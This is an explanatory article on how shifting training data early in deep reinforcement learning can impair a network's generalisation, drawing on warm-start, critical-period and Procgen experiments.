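# Why non-stationary data collection can permanently damage generalisation in deep reinforcement learning agents

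## How a learning agent changes its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. The agent's training data come from its own actions, whereas an image classifier usually learns from a fixed collection of labelled pictures. An agent that plays a video game badly gathers experience mostly of the opening seconds. As it improves, it reaches later stages, and its training data change.

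Most of this change is temporary, because the data settle once the agent's behaviour does, but the harm to the network may last. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a network which learns first from unrepresentative early data can be permanently affected by it, and can then do worse in unfamiliar environments. Non-stationarity here means change over time in the training inputs or in the targets the network has to fit, and it is transient if it fades as training settles. Their first evidence came from an image classifier, where an early disturbance barely changed final training accuracy but lowered accuracy on new images. If the same holds for agents, the problem will not show up in the training score.

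### The training loop

At each time step, the agent receives the current state of its environment (in a video game, roughly what is on the screen), picks an action, and gets a reward and the next state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training aims to raise the expected value of the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

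Many agents also learn a value function, V(s), an estimate of the return still to come from state s under the current policy. In actor-critic methods the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. After each step the critic supplies an advantage:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic's estimate for s is 5 points, the agent collects 1 point, and the discounted estimate for s′ is 6. The advantage is then +2, and training makes that action more likely in s. A negative advantage makes it less likely. The training data doesn't label the correct action, so an error in the critic directly affects how the policy is updated.

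The critic trains on a target of the same form, r + γV(s′), which includes its own estimate of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping. The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, is to play each episode to the end and add up the real rewards. Igl's doctoral thesis, *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes a trade-off between the two. Bootstrapping gives less noisy targets, but any error in the current estimate biases them.

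Much of the evidence on this topic comes from agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Each round of PPO begins with several copies of the agent playing in parallel under the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The program computes the advantages, makes several passes over the batch to update the network, and throws the batch away. To stop the policy from lurching, the updates maximise the average of

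min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where ρ is the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. With ε = 0.2, the objective offers no further gain once a good action has become 20% more likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with a random policy scored at 0 and the best result at 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping restrains the change within a round. It puts no limit on how far the policy, and with it the data, can drift over hundreds of rounds.

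On-policy methods learn only from fresh experience, and PPO is still the default choice among them, as *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) notes. Off-policy methods also learn from experience that older policies collected. They store it in a replay buffer, from which they draw training batches. The distinction is not strict, since even PPO's second pass over a batch uses data from a slightly outdated policy.

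Deep reinforcement learning adopted the replay buffer partly to counter shifting data. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that an agent learning on-policy determines its own next training sample. If its best action switches from moving left to moving right, its training data shift from mostly left-hand samples to mostly right-hand ones. Drawing at random from a buffer averages over many past behaviours, which smooths these swings but doesn't eliminate the drift. The agent in that paper trained for 10 million frames and kept only the latest million, so the contents of the buffer could turn over about ten times in a run.

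Agents learn poorly from data that a very different policy collected, which makes it hard to wait until the data have settled and then train a new network from scratch. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) measured this on 14 Atari games with Rainbow, a successor to the 2013 algorithm, by varying the age of the oldest data in a buffer of one million steps. The oldest data are normally 250,000 network updates old. Making them ten times as old lowered median performance by 57%, and making them a tenth as old raised it by 17%. With a larger buffer, two games with very rare rewards went against the trend. Igl and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch on old experience is not workable. A new agent that gathers its own experience would start as a beginner and go through the same early phase again.

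### Three ways the data move

The environment itself may be perfectly stable through all of this. Igl and colleagues list at least three kinds of non-stationarity that arise anyway.

The states that the agent visits change with its policy. The discounted state distribution makes this precise:

d_π(s) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(Sₜ = s | S₀ ∼ p₀, Aₜ ∼ π(·|Sₜ), Sₜ₊₁ ∼ T(Sₜ, Aₜ))

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Pr(Sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t when the starting state is drawn from p₀, the policy π picks each action Aₜ, and the environment's rules T produce each next state. The factor γᵗ gives later visits less weight, so d_π(s) measures how much of the agent's discounted experience falls on state s. d_π is a distribution only in a loose sense, because in an endless task its values add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Multiplying them by 1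 − γ gives proper probabilities. While p₀ and T stay fixed throughout training, π changes at every update, and d_π changes with it.

A constructed example shows the size of the effect. An agent starts in the first of four rooms in a row, separated by doors. If it fails to get through a door, the episode ends. Entering the fourth room earns a reward of 1 and also ends the episode. The agent passes each door with probability 0.3 early in training and 0.9 later. Rewards are not discounted, to keep the arithmetic simple.

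| Room | Episodes that reach it, early | Episodes that reach it, late | Expected reward from here, early | Expected reward from here, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 0.027 | 0.729 |
| Second | 30% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Third | 9% | 81% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 2.7% | 72.9% | episode over | episode over |

The early agent reaches the fourth room in 0.3³ = 2.7% of episodes and the late agent in 0.9³ = 72.9%. If each room entered counts as one training example, a thousand episodes from the early agent produce 1,417 examples, of which 1,300 come from the first two rooms and 27 from the fourth. A thousand episodes from the late agent produce 3,439 examples, including 729 from the fourth room. The network's early updates therefore come almost entirely from the first two rooms. In a real game the imbalance may well be worse, because an agent that can't open a door often stays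 where it is and keeps collecting examples of the same room.

The two right-hand columns show the second kind of non-stationarity. The correct value of a state depends on what the agent will do next, so it changes when the policy changes. The first room looks the same throughout training, but its true value rises 27-fold, from 0.027 to 0.729. A critic that had fitted the early values perfectly would be badly wrong about that room by the end.

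Bootstrapping adds a third kind, which would remain even if the policy stopped changing. Suppose the agent's chance of getting through each door stays at 0.9 and the critic's estimates all start at zero. After one round of full updates, the third room has the right value, 0.9, because the reward lies just beyond its door. The second room is still at zero because its target was 0.9 times the critic's estimate for the third room, which was zero when the round began. The second room rises to 0.81 in the second round, and the first room reaches 0.729 in the third. The first room's target was therefore 0 for two rounds and then 0.729, although neither the agent's behaviour nor the environment changed. A real network moves only part of the way to its targets at each update, so the targets change gradually. The advantage is computed from the same estimates, so the policy's updates change too.

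An agent that used pure Monte Carlo targets would escape the third kind and still face the other two.

### Measuring generalisation

Generalising means getting new data right, as opposed to fitting the training data. Igl and colleagues make a claim about generalisation, so testing it requires environments where an agent can fit its training data well and still do badly on new data. A classic Atari game is poorly suited to this because the agent repeatedly meets nearly identical situations in both training and testing.

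*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 purpose-built video games. A program generates each game's levels, varying the layout, artwork and object placement, and can produce a practically unlimited number of them. The agent receives small colour images and chooses among 15 actions. In the standard test, it trains on 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one, then plays levels from the whole range, nearly all of them new to it. To average over games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each game's return R to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R_min and R_max are fixed for each game, so that scores mostly fall between 0 and 1.

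The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen ones. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a policy π as

E_train,π[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_test,π[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)]

where E stands for the average over episodes. The gaps in Procgen were large from the start. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close them. In another experiment they trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, much as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels, and when the levels came in random order they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

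A generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's scores on training levels and on unseen levels, so it doesn't show how high either score is. The gap can be small because the agent plays unseen levels well or because it plays all levels badly, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their own small gaps had the second cause. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes comparing both scores with those of an agent acting at random on the same levels, which takes little compute. In the game Heist, after 25 million steps of PPO, the trained agents scored 6.94 on training levels, where random play scores 3.54, and 3.00 on unseen levels, where random play scores 3.15. The gap was 3.94 because the agents had learned their training levels but transferred nothing measurable to unseen ones.

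How actions are chosen at test time matters just as much. A policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, after 8 million steps, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. In Fruitbot, the most probable action did better than sampling. Keshari inspected the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. All eleven that tested on unseen levels sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents (the family that includes PPO), nine of them without any explicit setting at the point of evaluation. Sampling doesn't make their numbers wrong, because they measured training and test scores the same way, but those numbers can't be compared with figures from a project that doesn't sample.

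Keshari's study covers eight of the 16 games at the easy setting, and most of its agents trained for less time than is standard, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger agents. Beating random play is also a low bar. The advice to look at both training and test scores still holds, and it matters for judging any remedy, because a method can shrink the gap between them simply by making the agent worse at its training levels. In Starpilot, Keshari compared two network designs whose gaps differed clearly, but the whole difference came from the training levels, and neither design was detectably better on unseen levels. Igl and colleagues predict a more specific pattern, in which two networks have equal training scores but the one with the more disturbed history has a lower test score.

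### Forgetting, overfitting and lost plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on new data, is nearly the opposite of the problem described here. As Igl and colleagues observe, early data could do no lasting damage if networks simply forgot their early training. They worry that something from that period survives. Their remedy, ITER, is designed to cause forgetting by training a fresh network to copy the old one's outputs. Work on catastrophic forgetting instead aims to preserve early learning. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) lists keeping the agent from forgetting early data as one benefit of a replay buffer.

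Ordinary overfitting can happen even when the data doesn't change, because a network trained on too few levels can learn features specific to those levels. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a racing agent that turned right on an unfamiliar track and crashed because the first turn of its training track had gone right. The gap between training and test scores on Procgen doesn't show how much is due to this kind of overfitting and how much to a changing data stream, though a good part is surely ordinary overfitting, since the gap shrinks as the number of levels grows. Separating the two effects requires comparing two networks that finish training on identical data and differ only in their earlier training. Overfitting to the final data should hurt both, so any difference in their test scores has to come from the earlier training.

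The third related problem is loss of plasticity. Plasticity is a network's remaining ability to learn, which includes both fitting new training data and generalising from them, though researchers don't always distinguish the two. A network can lose the ability to fit new data when, for instance, many of its units go dead, meaning that they output zero for every input and so receive no further updates. The classifiers of Igl and colleagues kept this ability, since they fitted their final training data almost perfectly and fell short only on new images.

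These distinctions are hard to test in a working agent. Changing an agent's early data also changes what it explores later, while holding the data fixed makes it learn from experience that its own policy would not have produced. Igl and colleagues gave this as their reason for starting with image classification, where the experimenter decides exactly which data the network gets and when.

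## Image-classification experiments on early changes in the data

In image-classification experiments, the experimenter controls the data at every stage of training, regardless of what the network has learned so far. These experiments usually use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Training on half the data first

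A company that receives new data every day would rather update its existing network than train a new one. Such an update is called a warm start because training begins from the previous round's weights instead of random ones. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) measured how much this harms generalisation. They randomly split the training images into two halves, trained a network on one half until it converged, and then continued training it on all the images. For comparison, they trained a second network from random weights on all the images from the start.

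The experiments compared fresh and warm starts in ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network), a plain three-layer network, and logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. All the models used Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of new pictures that each model classified correctly, with the fresh start first and the warm start second.

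| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.0 / 74.4 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 93.6 / 93.5 |
| Three-layer network | 39.4 / 36.1 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 76.7 / 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 / 33.3 | 10.2 / 9.9 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the warm start lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The same kind of network scored 70.5% after training on only half the data. Adding the second half raised that score by 7.5 points when the network had all the data from the start, but by only 3.9 points when the second half arrived later. The early data were a random half of the final data, so they differed from the full set only in size.

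Logistic regression lost half a point or less, about as much as its scores varied between runs. Its training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training reaches the same lowest loss from any starting point. A deep network's loss has many low points. Networks at several of these points can fit the training pictures equally well but perform differently on new ones, and the starting weights affect which point training reaches.

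Ash and Adams found that a few epochs (passes through the training data) on half the data were enough to lower the network's final accuracy. They saved the network's weights every five epochs during the first phase and began a second phase from each saved copy. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*. With the Adam optimiser, they saw the drop in accuracy after five to ten epochs, before the network had fitted the first half perfectly. Stopping the first phase early therefore doesn't prevent the damage. They also added the data in several stages instead of two. Final accuracy fell as the number of stages rose, and it fell further when the stages differed in the classes they contained. Wider and deeper networks had the problem too.

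The obvious suspicion is that the network has simply overfitted the first half and that ordinary regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting, would prevent it. Ash and Adams tested a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), a penalty on overconfident predictions, and training on deliberately distorted pictures. With the strongest weight penalty, the warm-started ResNet rose to 63.9%, but the fresh one rose to 72.7%. With the weakest, the figures were 50.4% and 55.1%. The penalty made both networks better and did nothing to bring them together. (These runs used stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the plain method of nudging the weights after each small batch, which gave lower scores than Adam.)

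### Three kinds of early disturbance

Ash and Adams changed their training data once, whereas an agent's data drift over thousands of updates. An agent's training targets are also unreliable, because the critic is often wrong early on. Igl and colleagues built both features into a classification experiment. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs and altered the training data during the first 1,000. For the remaining 1,500 epochs, every network trained on the full set with correct labels. They never altered the test images.

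In one condition, the network starts with a small fraction of the pictures and receives roughly 50 more after each epoch. Each epoch repeats the available pictures as needed to keep the number of updates constant. This loosely imitates an agent that reaches more states as its policy improves. In the wrong-label condition, the network has all the pictures from the start, but each has a randomly chosen incorrect label, and the experimenters correct 50 of these labels per epoch. Each incorrect label stays the same until it is corrected, much like the errors of a critic with a consistent bias. The noisy-label condition is the same except that the remaining incorrect labels change at random every epoch, which imitates a critic whose errors fluctuate.

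| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error | Test error relative to undisturbed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.17% ± 0.09 | 14.8% ± 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Noisy labels | 0.19% ± 0.09 | 16.8% ± 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Wrong labels | 0.20% ± 0.08 | 19.2% ± 0.43 | 1.30 |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% ± 0.08 | 23.4% ± 0.83 | 1.58 |

The largest difference in training error was 0.03 percentage points, or about 15 of 50,000 pictures, which is well within the variation between runs. On the test set, the network with the growing dataset misclassified about 860 more of the 10,000 pictures than the undisturbed network did.

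The growing dataset did the most harm, which is a little surprising because its labels were always correct. Starting with a few pictures, repeated many times, was worse than starting with 50,000 pictures that all had false labels. The other two conditions may rank as they do because a network can memorise wrong labels that stay fixed, but not labels that change every epoch. Igl and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call legacy features, which the network learned from the early data and keeps using although it could learn better ones.

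The undisturbed network had 2,500 epochs of clean data and the others had 1,500. The extra clean training probably doesn't explain any of the difference between them, because the test accuracy of the disturbed networks had levelled off long before the end.

Later work has confirmed the basic pattern on other data. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, combined small early datasets with wrong labels because an agent also begins with little data and poor targets. They used four image collections, each with a different type of network. In the first phase, they trained each network on between 10% and 100% of the images, with random labels on up to half of them. In the second, they used the full set with correct labels. They trained for more epochs on the smaller subsets to keep the number of updates the same. Test accuracy fell as the early data became scarcer or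 noisier, and fell most when it was both. Training accuracy ended close to perfect in every case.

Lee and colleagues then took the harshest combination, 10% of the pictures with half the labels random, and tried a range of known remedies on it. Four were designed to preserve plasticity, meaning the ability to fit new training data, for example by reviving dead units. They made the training loss fall faster but did not improve accuracy on new pictures. Weight penalties helped, as did data augmentation, which shows the network randomly altered versions of each picture, but a gap remained. Resetting methods, including Ash and Adams's shrink-and-perturb, worked best. If the networks had lost the ability to learn in general, the four plasticity remedies should have helped. The networks could still fit new data but had lost some of their ability to generalise from it.

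### Whether the damage is permanent

Igl and colleagues called the effect permanent because test accuracy stayed low through 1,500 epochs of clean data. Throughout those epochs, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was a constant 0.0003. The network also had no batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range. Igl and colleagues made both choices because they are standard practice in reinforcement learning, so the conditions are reasonably close to how agents train. But they are less suitable for testing whether a network could recover under training designed to help it.

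The missing batch normalisation probably doesn't cause the harm, since Ash and Adams's ResNets had it and were still harmed. The learning rate matters much more. Ash and Adams tried every combination of three learning rates (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and four batch sizes in each phase of training. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little relation to the weights they started the second phase with, so they seem to have recovered by forgetting the first phase.

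In another experiment, Ash and Adams compared accuracy and training time. A fresh network reached 55.2% in 34 minutes, and a plain warm start reached 50.8% in about 14 minutes. When they added strong random noise to the half-trained weights before the second phase, accuracy recovered to 54.4%, but training took 165 minutes. This has no practical use for a company, which could train a new network in about a fifth of the time. But because accuracy recovered almost completely, the result is evidence against Igl and colleagues' claim that the damage is permanent.

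Berariu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold in the second phase removed much of the difference. They suggest that training has an exploratory stage, in which large, noisy updates move the network past narrow minima of the loss, and a later stage, in which it settles into whichever minimum it has reached. Wide minima tend to generalise better. A network already trained on similar pictures produces smaller, less noisy updates when the new ones arrive, so it explores less and settles into a narrower minimum. A higher learning rate amplifies the remaining noise. They present this as a hypothesis, and the learning-rate result is consistent with it but does not rule out other explanations.

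The most direct test of permanence comes from research on critical periods, windows early in development when poor sensory input can do lasting harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, blurred the CIFAR-10 pictures at the start of training and found that, if the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error could be up to three times as high, even after 160 more epochs with sharp pictures. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated this in October 2025 with a ResNet-18 and changed one thing. In the standard design the learning rate starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 3% per epoch. After n epochs of blurred pictures it has therefore fallen to

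0.1 × 0.97ⁿ

The learning rate is 0.054 after 20 epochs and 0.0014 after 140. A network that trains longer on blurred pictures therefore also starts its clean training with smaller steps, and either could cause the damage. Pawlak separated the two by resetting the learning rate to 0.1 when the sharp pictures arrived, which nearly closed the gap to a network trained on sharp pictures throughout. Pawlak also tried a warm start, using only 1,000 pictures (2% of the training set) in the first phase. This did more damage than the blur when the learning rate was not reset, but resetting it eliminated the gap. Higher restart rates gave better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after only 20 or 40 epochs made things worse, because the rate would otherwise still have been 0.03 or more.

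A shrinking learning rate can't be the whole story, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant one, though it took longer to develop. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, offer a reason why a constant rate may not be constant in effect. In many networks with normalisation, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. What counts then is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights, and weights tend to grow during training. If η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, the effective learning rate is

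η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, and η / ‖θ‖ for methods such as Adam.

When the weights double in size, the effective learning rate drops to a quarter in plain gradient descent and to a half with Adam, even if the learning rate setting stays the same. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on all of it for another 70. To prevent the drop, they scaled each layer's weights back to their original size after every update. They also raised the learning rate again when the second phase began. With both measures, final accuracy was the same regardless of how much data the first phase had used. Raising the rate while letting the weights grow did not work as well. Another version, which raises the rate when it detects a sudden jump in the training loss, closed the accuracy gap without advance notice of when the data would change.

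Given these results, "permanent" is too strong a word for the damage to classifiers. The damage lasts as long as training continues with small steps, possibly indefinitely, but large steps can undo most or all of it. These recoveries followed early training on blurred pictures or small datasets, always with correct labels. The growing dataset did the most harm in the experiment of Igl and colleagues, so the recoveries cover something close to their worst case, but it is still unknown whether a restart also repairs the effect of wrong labels.

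### Gradual and abrupt change

Most of the experiments on recovery switched suddenly from one dataset to another, while an agent's policy usually changes a little at a time. If gradual change were harmless, these findings would have little relevance to agents. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) argues that much of the reported damage occurs because the changes are abrupt.

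Liu and Mou trained a network on a long series of tasks. In random labelling, every picture receives a random label, the network memorises the labels, and then all the labels change. They ran this on MNIST handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs with 200 classes. Random labels contain no pattern to discover, so the experiment measures plasticity only as the ability to fit new training data. They ran a similar memorisation task with random strings of text. To measure generalisation, they used two other series of tasks. One rearranges the pixels of handwritten characters in a new way for each task, and the other trains a small language model on a new letter cipher each time.

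To make the changes gradual, they divided each transition into 50 steps. For random labelling they blended the labels. Let y_old and y_new be the old and new labels, written as a probability for each class, let u be the distribution that gives every class the same probability, and let α rise from 0 to 1 during the transition. The target is then

(1 − 2α)·y_old + 2α·u in the first half, and (2α − 1)·y_new + (2 − 2α)·u in the second.

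With ten classes and α = 0.25, the old label has a probability of 0.55 and each of the other labels has a probability of 0.05. For the pixel task, they averaged the old and new versions of each picture. A more general method, which they call task sampling, mixes examples from the two tasks in changing proportions.

With abrupt changes, a simple network on MNIST went from 100% training accuracy to random guessing within 50 tasks. In a comparison of step sizes, accuracy began to drop sharply after about 20 tasks when changes were abrupt. Making each transition in two steps delayed the decline, and using 50 steps kept accuracy almost perfect. In the main MNIST experiment, however, accuracy fell slightly after task 35 even with gradual transitions. The cipher task gave a similar result for generalisation. Under abrupt changes, the score on new text fell to 20% after 50 tasks, while task sampling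 kept it high. On the pixel task, abrupt changes reduced test accuracy by only about 10% over 100 tasks, so there was less for gradual change to improve.

Liu and Mou explain this with a geometrical argument. They treat the training loss as a landscape over all possible weight settings, with the trained network near the bottom of a basin. An abrupt change of task replaces the landscape and may leave the network with only poor minima nearby. A small change shifts the basin slightly. If the network is still inside it, gradient descent will move the network to the new bottom, and the next small change can follow.

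The proof makes this precise for a particular kind of change. The loss goes from f(x) to f(Wx), where x stands for the weights and W is a matrix close to the identity, the matrix that changes nothing. The old bottom x* then moves to W⁻¹x*. Suppose that the basin has radius r, and choose any distance c smaller than r. Define

ε = (r − c) / (r − c + ‖x*‖)

If W is close enough to the identity, the bottom moves by at most ε‖x*‖, which equals (r − c)(1 − ε). If training had already brought the weights within c(1 − ε) of the old bottom, their distance from the new one is at most

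c(1 − ε) + (r − c)(1 − ε) = r(1 − ε)

and r(1 − ε) is the radius that the proof guarantees for the new basin. With r = 1, c = 0.5 and ‖x*‖ = 9.5, for example, ε is 0.05. The bottom can move by up to 0.475, the weights can start up to 0.475 from the old bottom, and the total of 0.95 just fits inside the new basin. Repeating the argument carries the network through a large change in many small steps.

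The proof depends on the strong assumption that a change of task only stretches or rotates the loss landscape slightly. New labels or images may not have this effect. The proof also covers only the training loss. If the network starts in a basin that fits the data well but generalises badly, the proof implies that gradual change will keep it there.

That would explain why gradual change did so much harm in the experiment of Igl and colleagues. Their dataset grew in about a thousand tiny steps, far more than the 50 that Liu and Mou used, and test error still rose by 8.6 points. Berariu and colleagues had a similar result when they replaced the sudden switch from half the data to all of it with a smooth one. They drew each training picture from the full set with probability

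p = 1 − γ^(50n/N)

and otherwise from the initial half, where n is the current update, N is the total number of updates and γ sets the speed of the transition. With γ = 0.9, for instance, 93% of the draws would come from the full set by the middle of training. The loss of accuracy was still there, even when the bias towards the initial half lasted for only a small number of epochs.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments make different comparisons. Liu and Mou compare gradual change with abrupt change over dozens of tasks, and much of what they measure is whether the network can still fit its training data. Igl and colleagues compare gradual change with no change, and they measure accuracy on new pictures when the network fits its training data almost perfectly. Gradual change can easily be better than abrupt change and worse than no change. The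 tasks also differ. In random labelling, what the network memorised for one task is useless for the next, and at the midpoint of each blended transition the target for every picture is the same uniform distribution, so the network has to unlearn its old answers before it learns new ones. With a growing dataset, the network never has to unlearn anything, because the old pictures and their labels remain correct.

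The experiments with growing data are the closer match for agents. An agent that has learned to handle the first room of a game still needs that skill when it reaches the third. A changing value target falls between the two, since the old answer becomes wrong but usually not in a random way. Igl and colleagues also ran a version with one sudden switch, but its phases lasted 700 and 800 epochs, so comparing it with the gradual version can't show how much the gradual transition helped.

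### What a classifier leaves out

Image experiments cannot show how large the effect is in an agent. Igl and colleagues say they were not trying to imitate reinforcement learning exactly or to separate the effects of its different kinds of non-stationarity. Starting with every label wrong is a much cruder disturbance than using a critic early in training, whose estimates may be poor but are rarely all false.

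The amount of repetition also differs. The classifiers made 1,500 passes over their final, clean dataset, while PPO in Igl and colleagues' Procgen experiments made three passes over each batch before discarding it. An agent with 500 training levels sees similar scenes repeatedly, so it can still memorise, but it has no long final period of training on a fixed dataset unless its policy stops changing.

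The largest omission in these experiments is the way an agent's behaviour changes its own training data, although image data were attractive precisely because they exclude this. A classifier's training data stay the same however badly it generalises, whereas an agent that generalises badly acts badly in unfamiliar states, which changes what it learns from next. It may keep entering those states and collect the experience it needs to correct itself. It may also learn to avoid them, or fail before reaching them, and so never correct the weakness. The damage to generalisation could therefore be smaller or larger in agents than in classifiers, depending on which happens more often, and experiments with a fixed set of images cannot settle this.

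Repeatedly raising the learning rate, the remedy that worked best for classifiers, is harder to apply in reinforcement learning. With bootstrapping, a large update in the wrong direction can corrupt the targets for later updates. When Lyle and colleagues tried it on agents playing Atari games, the agents improved in several games but became unstable in others, including Seaquest. They got better results by stopping the increases after 40 million frames and keeping the rate low afterwards. These scores come from the games the agents trained on, so they don't show whether the same schedule would help on unseen levels.

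## What persists inside the network

A disturbed classifier gives almost the same answers on its training pictures as an undisturbed one, so the lasting difference must lie in how it arrives at them. Igl and colleagues looked for that difference by treating the network as two parts. Everything up to the last hidden layer is the encoder, which turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the representation. The last layer is a linear classifier on top of it:

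y = softmax(Wφ(x) + b)

W and b are the last layer's weights, and softmax turns that layer's scores into a probability for each class. A feature is an aspect of the input that the encoder responds to.

The legacy-feature hypothesis attributes the lasting damage to features the network learned from earlier data. When the training data change, training tends to reuse an old feature that works well enough on the new data instead of building a new one. The old feature may generalise worse, for example because it came from a smaller or less varied dataset. Unless later training replaces it, the network will keep generalising worse too.

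A constructed example shows how this could happen without any loss in training performance. An agent has to leave a room through a visible door, and it trains on 100 layouts, 80 of which have the door on the right. Its early data come only from those 80, so the network learns "go right". When the other 20 layouts are added, that rule is still correct 80% of the time, and the network can handle the exceptions by memorising an incidental detail of each one, such as a crack in a particular wall. It would then score 100% in training but 80% on new layouts with the same mix, assuming the memorised details neither help when the door is elsewhere nor trigger wrong turns when it is on the right. The rule "go to the door" would score 100% on both, but once the network gets every training layout right, very little error remains to push it towards that rule.

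Igl and colleagues predicted that early training would do harm only if it left features that are relevant to the later task but not the best available, because later training would drop useless features and would not need to replace the best ones. They also predicted that a network with these legacy features would use more features overall, to cover the cases that the old ones get wrong. The agent in the example needs "go right" and up to 20 separate details, although the door alone would be enough.

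### The two-phase test

To test the prediction about relevance, Igl and colleagues replaced the gradual disturbances of their main experiment with a single switch. They first trained a ResNet-18 for 700 epochs on a version of CIFAR-10 in which only a fraction f of the examples were unmodified. As in the main experiment, the rest either had fixed wrong labels, had changing wrong labels or were missing. They then trained the same network for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset.

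After each phase, they froze the encoder and fitted a new linear classifier to its representation, using the full training set with correct labels. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on the test pictures. Accuracy after the first phase measures how relevant the early features are to the real task, and accuracy after the second measures how well the final network generalises. They needed a new classifier because the original last layer had learned from bad data and might assign good features to the wrong classes.

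Igl and colleagues varied f to produce early features ranging from nearly useless to as good as those of an undisturbed network. When the early features supported only about 30% accuracy (guessing would give 10%), the final network did nearly as well as an undisturbed one, but its accuracy was markedly lower when they supported around 60%. As the hypothesis predicts, better early features could therefore lead to lower final accuracy.

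The drop occurred at much smaller values of f with missing pictures than with false labels. This is probably because the network can still learn something relevant from a few correctly labelled pictures alone, but learns very little from them when they are mixed with tens of thousands of false labels.

The result also helps explain why networks that began with every label wrong in the main experiment ended up with a clearly higher test error, even though useless early features seem harmless. The experimenters corrected the labels gradually, so the networks passed through every intermediate fraction of wrong labels, including those that produce mediocre but usable features, which a sudden switch from useless to clean data would skip.

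Networks given nearly useless early data still reached good final results, which Igl and colleagues take as evidence that neither dead units nor any general loss of flexibility is the main cause. A network full of dead units should struggle whatever it learns next, and there is no obvious reason why mediocre data would kill more units than useless data. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their warm-started ResNet-18 reached 70.4% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 83.5% for a fresh one. Neither ReDo, which gives nearly inactive units new weights, nor CReLU, which passes on both the positive and the negative part of each signal so that one is always active, improved this (68.2% and 67.8%). Dead units may still matter somewhat. In their 2025 work on grokking, Lyle and colleagues found that training settings with more dead units overall also lost more performance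 from warm starts, although extra dead units after a small first dataset did not reliably go with a large loss in performance.

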